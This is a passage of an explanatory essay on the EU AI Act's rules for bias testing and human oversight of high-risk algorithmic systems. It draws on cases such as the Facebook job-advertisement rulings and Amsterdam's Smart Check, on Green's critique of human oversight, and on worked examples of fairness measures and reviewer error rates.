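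The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes human oversight as effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, such as preventing harm or promoting fairness, and contrasts meaningful oversight with a procedural formality (EDPS, 2025). An employer can meet that standard for gaps between groups only if someone compares results across those groups. The comparison has to include final decisions as well as the software's recommendations, because reviewers can add a gap of their own, as Kentucky's judges did. It also has to reach someone who can change the model, the threshold or the instructions to reviewers, which a recruiter who can only accept or reject the next applicant cannot do.

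## The EU AI Act: rules on bias testing and human oversight

The European Union's AI Act gives duties to both the developer of an AI system, which it calls the provider, and the organisation that uses it, which it calls the deployer. In hiring, for example, the developer can change the software but rarely sees whom the employer hires, while a recruiter judges one applicant at a time and usually can't change the software. The Act's most detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists certain high-risk uses in areas such as hiring, credit, education, welfare, policing and the courts, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

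### Duties postponed to 2027 and 2028

Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III,
- 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I,
- 2 August 2030 for older systems intended for public authorities.

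Older systems that only private companies use have no deadline to comply. They are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the exemption covers every copy of the same model. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the unchanged tool to new customers for years. A vendor that later discovers a bias may hesitate to redesign the tool, because a significant change would make all the duties apply at once.

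Some of the Act already applies. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025 and transparency rules in August 2026. Neither does much to help someone ranked low for a job or a loan by ordinary software, because the bans are narrow and the transparency rules mainly cover things like chatbots and AI-generated images.

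Until the high-risk duties start, such a person has to rely on older law. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right, with exceptions, not to face significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". An organisation can try to avoid this rule by having an employee sign off each result. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

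Suing for damages remains difficult. The Commission withdrew its proposed rules on AI liability in February 2025 (Bauer, 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*). New product liability rules, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, make it easier to prove that a product was defective. But they cover harm such as injury and property damage, not discrimination in itself.

### Facebook's job advertisements

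Equality law can apply to a biased algorithm without special rules on AI. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's way of choosing who sees job advertisements was discriminatory, and France's equality regulator reached the same conclusion that October. Both decisions followed an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, as Napolitano (2026) recounts in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*. The advertisements did not target either sex, but in France women made up 93 per cent of the audience for a preschool teacher's job and 6 per cent for a mechanic's.

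Facebook's owner, Meta, argued that its algorithms simply look for the people most interested in an advertisement, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine. This may describe the software accurately, but it does not answer the complaint. If few women have clicked on advertisements for mechanics' jobs, an algorithm that predicts clicks well will hide the next one from nearly all women, including some who would have applied.

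Because the gap was so wide, the regulators could also find discrimination without deciding which measure of fairness applies or how large a difference is acceptable. If women had made up 45 per cent of the audience, the regulators would have had to decide both.

The case depended on someone choosing to investigate, because a woman who never sees an advertisement can't complain about it. Neither regulator can fine a company. Global Witness could test Facebook from outside by placing advertisements, but outsiders can't test an employer's private screening tool this way. The AI Act should help, because it gives equality bodies access to documents it requires companies to keep. They request these documents from the national authority that enforces the Act, which must obtain them from the company if necessary. The Act also lists software for placing targeted job advertisements as high-risk.

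### What Article 10 requires of the data

Article 10 covers the data that providers use to train and test high-risk systems. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". Providers must examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases, but the Act does not require them to remove every bias.

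Two less prominent requirements in Article 10 address faults that ordinary bias tests miss. Providers must state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". The developer of the American health-care algorithm would have had to state that it used cost as a measure of need. An auditor would then have known to check that assumption, although stating it would not have made it true. Providers must also take account of the setting in which people will use the system. This requirement should reveal mismatches like the one in Amsterdam, where the city trained Smart Check on people whom staff had already investigated and then used it on all applicants.

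Testing for bias by ethnicity requires information about ethnicity. The GDPR generally forbids organisations to process such information, along with data on religion, health and sexual orientation. The AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias, now in Article 4a. An organisation may use the exception only if:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job,
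- it limits reuse of the data and protects them, for example by replacing names with codes,
- it controls and records who has access,
- no other party receives or sees the data,
- it deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first,
- it records why it needed the data.

The original Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment extended it to deployers and to other AI systems, while stating that the wider permission "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. The amendment took effect in July 2026, so organisations can use the permission well before the high-risk duties begin.

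An employer that is allowed to use data on ethnicity still has to ask applicants for the information, and many may decline, as the gaps in New York City's audits suggest. The duty to delete the data also makes continued monitoring harder. Amsterdam corrected a bias during testing, then found the opposite bias once the system was in use. An organisation that had deleted its data after the correction would need to collect more to detect the new bias.

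The ban on sharing makes outside audits harder, but an auditor can still write the tests, have the company's staff run them and receive only totals for each group, as Lighthouse Reports did in Amsterdam.

### Who decides what counts as fair?

Article 10 does not specify a measure of fairness or a maximum gap between groups. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are developing standards to fill in such details. The European Commission calls standards voluntary but "decisive for legal certainty". Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the requirements it covers.

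The Commission had asked the standards bodies to finish the standards by August 2025, but they did not. The first standard supporting the Act, on quality management, was cited in October 2026. The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft and opened for public comment the same month. The committee had earlier approved a technical specification on unwanted bias, but *Standardised bias?* points out that this is not a standard.

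Under the draft, as Napolitano describes it, a provider would identify the groups at risk, starting from the list of protected traits in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. For each risk, it would choose and justify a measure of fairness and set the tolerated error before testing. It would record all this in a "bias profile" within the system's technical documentation. The draft acknowledges that a system cannot do best on every measure at once, which the impossibility theorem implies.

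The choice of measure can determine whether a tool passes. Napolitano imagines two groups of 100 job applicants, with 50 qualified people in one and 20 in the other. Suppose a tool recommends 40 of the 50 and 16 of the 20, along with a tenth of the unqualified people in each group:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 45% | 24% | 21 points |
| Qualified people recommended | 80% | 80% | 0 |
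| Unqualified people recommended | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Recommended people who are qualified | 89% | 67% | 22 points |

A provider that chose equal error rates as its measure could report no gap, while one that chose equal selection rates or equally reliable recommendations would fail the same tool at any tolerance below 20 points. Setting the tolerance before testing prevents a provider from adjusting it to fit the results, but an experienced developer will often know in advance which measure its product is likely to pass.

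DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the draft, says the draft covers bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer". On its own, that phrase would let companies define bias as whatever they dislike. The list of protected traits partly prevents this, because a provider can't ignore a protected group merely because it finds the gap acceptable, though it can still choose how to measure the gap.

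A missed disease and a needless police stop call for different measures of fairness, so a single rule for all high-risk uses would suit some of them badly. That is a good reason to leave some choice to the provider, but legislators or sector regulators could instead set a measure for each use, or at least require companies to publish results on several. Teodorescu and colleagues propose a public dashboard that would show a system's results on different measures and whether anyone had independently audited them.

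Under the draft, only companies and authorities would see the bias profile, so applicants could not see which measure a provider had chosen. Most providers would also assess their own compliance. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can currently require an outside assessor. Providers can also conclude that a listed system is not high-risk because it does not pose a significant risk, but they must document and register that conclusion.

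The draft requires testing a system's data and output but only recommends testing its real-world outcomes. A hiring tool could therefore pass the required tests even if recruiters accept its suggestions for men more often than for women.

### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, oversight matters particularly where risks "persist despite the application of other requirements". The Act thus assumes that some errors will survive testing. The system must enable the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

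- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions,
- "remain aware" of automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly,
- disregard, override or reverse the output,
- stop the system.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, cites a trial in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans with and without AI. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made when using the AI. Bauer adds that an inspector can check whether a company has appointed and trained an overseer, but cannot easily tell whether that person can catch mistakes.

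For remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for a face, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, even though mistakes in these areas can be especially serious.

A second check helps less than it would if the two checkers' mistakes were independent, because both people struggle with the same faces. Suppose that software returns 1,000 wrong matches. Half are easy to reject, and each checker misses 5 per cent of them. The other half are close lookalikes, and each checker misses 50 per cent. The first checker lets through 275 wrong matches, or 27.5 per cent. The second lets through about 126 of those, rather than the 76 expected at the same 27.5 per cent rate, because 250 of the 275 are close lookalikes.

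Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. If they control the input data, they must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative.

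Deployers must also monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider writes. Unless those instructions call for a comparison between groups, Article 26 does not clearly require one. Six months of logs may also be too few to detect a difference. Over that period, an employer that receives 1,000 applications a month, a fifth of them from a minority group, would have 1,200 from that group and 4,800 from everyone else. If the tool recommends 47 per cent of the minority applicants and 50 per cent of the others, the employer has slightly less than an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

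### Green's case against human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty of them restrict only decisions that a machine makes alone, as the GDPR does. Others are stricter, such as Canada's requirement that a person make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system.

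Green argues that people cannot reliably do the oversight these policies assign them, and concludes that most research shows them failing at it. The Joint Research Centre's experiment supports his conclusion, since professionals gained little from good advice and still absorbed some of its bias. Allegheny County's hotline workers are a partial exception, because they followed the tool less often when its score was wrong.

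He also objects that the requirement itself does harm. An agency can defend a faulty algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision, which makes the system seem safer than it is. If something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency's managers can blame the caseworker who approved the result, even though they, not the caseworker, chose the algorithm.

The AI Act partly meets this objection by giving duties to both the provider and the deployer and by requiring that overseers have authority and support. But a company could satisfy an inspector with training certificates and job descriptions while its reviewers approve nearly everything.

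Green proposes "institutional oversight" of government algorithms rather than banning them or letting them run alone. This moves the main check to before an agency adopts a system. In the first stage, the agency must justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. It must also give evidence that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that the planned human oversight works. If it can't, it should not use the algorithm. In the second stage, the agency must publish its justification and wait for democratic review and approval.

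Amsterdam's Smart Check shows why the second stage matters. It would probably have passed much of the first stage, because the city had stated a purpose and its tests seemed to show that the model was fairer and more accurate than city staff. The Participation Council objected to the whole idea more than a year before the pilot, but it could only advise. It could have stopped the project if it had had the power to refuse approval.

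The AI Act requires some deployers, including public bodies, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. This assessment resembles Green's first stage, but the deployers do not need public approval.

A drawback of Green's proposal is that an agency must prove that a new algorithm improves decisions but can continue its old process without proof. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm. Yet a court that could not show that the judges' oversight worked would have to give up the algorithm and leave decisions to the judges. A fair version of Green's test would require the agency to measure its existing decisions too.

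### Reasons to keep a person involved

Oversight may be worthwhile even if it does not make decisions more accurate. Teodorescu and colleagues note that it can promote dignity, legitimacy and accountability. Someone who loses a welfare payment may reasonably want a person to listen, consider facts the form had no room for and explain the decision. Green himself accepts that individual justice needs human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context.

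This is a better argument for a proper appeal than for routine approval of every output, because an official who spends 20 seconds confirming a score has not listened to the person affected. But a right of appeal helps only people who know that something has gone wrong and have time to contest it.

Whether a person improves accuracy depends on two rates. Let e be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, c the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct, and w the share of right decisions that they spoil. Review reduces the number of errors only if

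e × c > (1 − e) × w

Suppose the software makes 10,000 decisions and 500 are wrong. Reviewers correct 30 per cent of the wrong decisions (150) but wrongly change 2 per cent of the 9,500 right ones (190), so errors rise from 500 to 540. If better software makes only 100 errors, the same reviewers correct 30 and add 198, so errors rise to 268. At these rates, reviewers reduce errors only when the software makes more than 625, so reviewers who help when software is poor can do harm once it improves.

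In a review cited in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern across more than a hundred studies. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination lost accuracy where the AI was better than the people and gained accuracy where it was not. This is a demanding comparison, since the combination can do worse than the better of the two and still do better than people working without AI.

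*Humanwashing* takes its name from greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate their environmental virtues. It objects to the phrase "human in the loop" for suggesting safety without saying what the person sees, when they can intervene or whether they ever change a result. The paper therefore advises asking for evidence of the person's effect. An agency could publish how often its reviewers override the software and how many of those overrides turn out to be right.

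Oversight may work better if it is carefully designed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, not by whether someone was present. An overseer needs enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. The paper divides oversight into three layers. In real-time oversight, someone corrects single outputs, as when a radiologist fixes an AI-written report. In systemic oversight, developers and others study many cases and can retrain the model or change how people use it. In compliance oversight, officials enforce legal and contractual duties. Group fairness is mainly a matter for systemic oversight, because it can be seen only in aggregate data.

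This framework does not show that the layers work in practice. One difficulty is that reviewers may become less vigilant. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports experiments in which systems that gave direct answers made people rely on them more over time. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people were less able to spot even obvious errors. Spatola recommends testing whether reviewers can still detect failures after long use and whether they have time to examine a case. An agency could do this by slipping known errors into the workload, which would also let it estimate c.

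The 2026 amendment weakens the Act's training requirement. Organisations originally had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. Now organisations must only "support the development" of that understanding and need not guarantee any particular level. They must still appoint trained overseers for high-risk systems.

### Which errors each level can correct

Since no single check catches every kind of error, a regulator has to match the check to the fault:

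| Level | What it can correct | What it tends to miss | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual review | Wrong or missing facts in a file, unusual circumstances | Gaps between groups, wrong predictions that look plausible | Required for high-risk systems |
| Monitoring of outcomes by group | Unequal selection or error rates, changes after launch, bias that reviewers add | Biased labels, gaps in small groups | Not clearly required; the draft standard only recommends testing real-world outcomes |
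| Outside audit | A badly chosen target, measure or tolerance, and results that insiders would rather not examine | Anything the auditor cannot access | Among Annex III uses, only biometric systems can require an outside assessment before launch |
| Refusal to deploy | Systems with an unacceptable purpose or errors that nobody can reduce enough | Bias in the process that stays in place | Bans on some practices, suspension when a system presents a risk |

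Reviewing individual decisions works best when the reviewer has information that the software lacks. A welfare officer can see that the software has counted a repaid loan as income, but cannot tell from one file whether the software flags women too often.

Monitoring by group would reveal that gap if the investigators who recorded the outcomes judged men and women by the same standard. An outside auditor can check the records, for example by having different investigators judge the same files without names. The auditor's findings will change little unless a regulator or the public can act on them.

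The Participation Council thought Smart Check should not exist, and none of these checks can resolve that objection. Refusing to deploy the system would, but the people who made the decisions before would then continue to make them, and the AI Act does not require anyone to test those people for bias.
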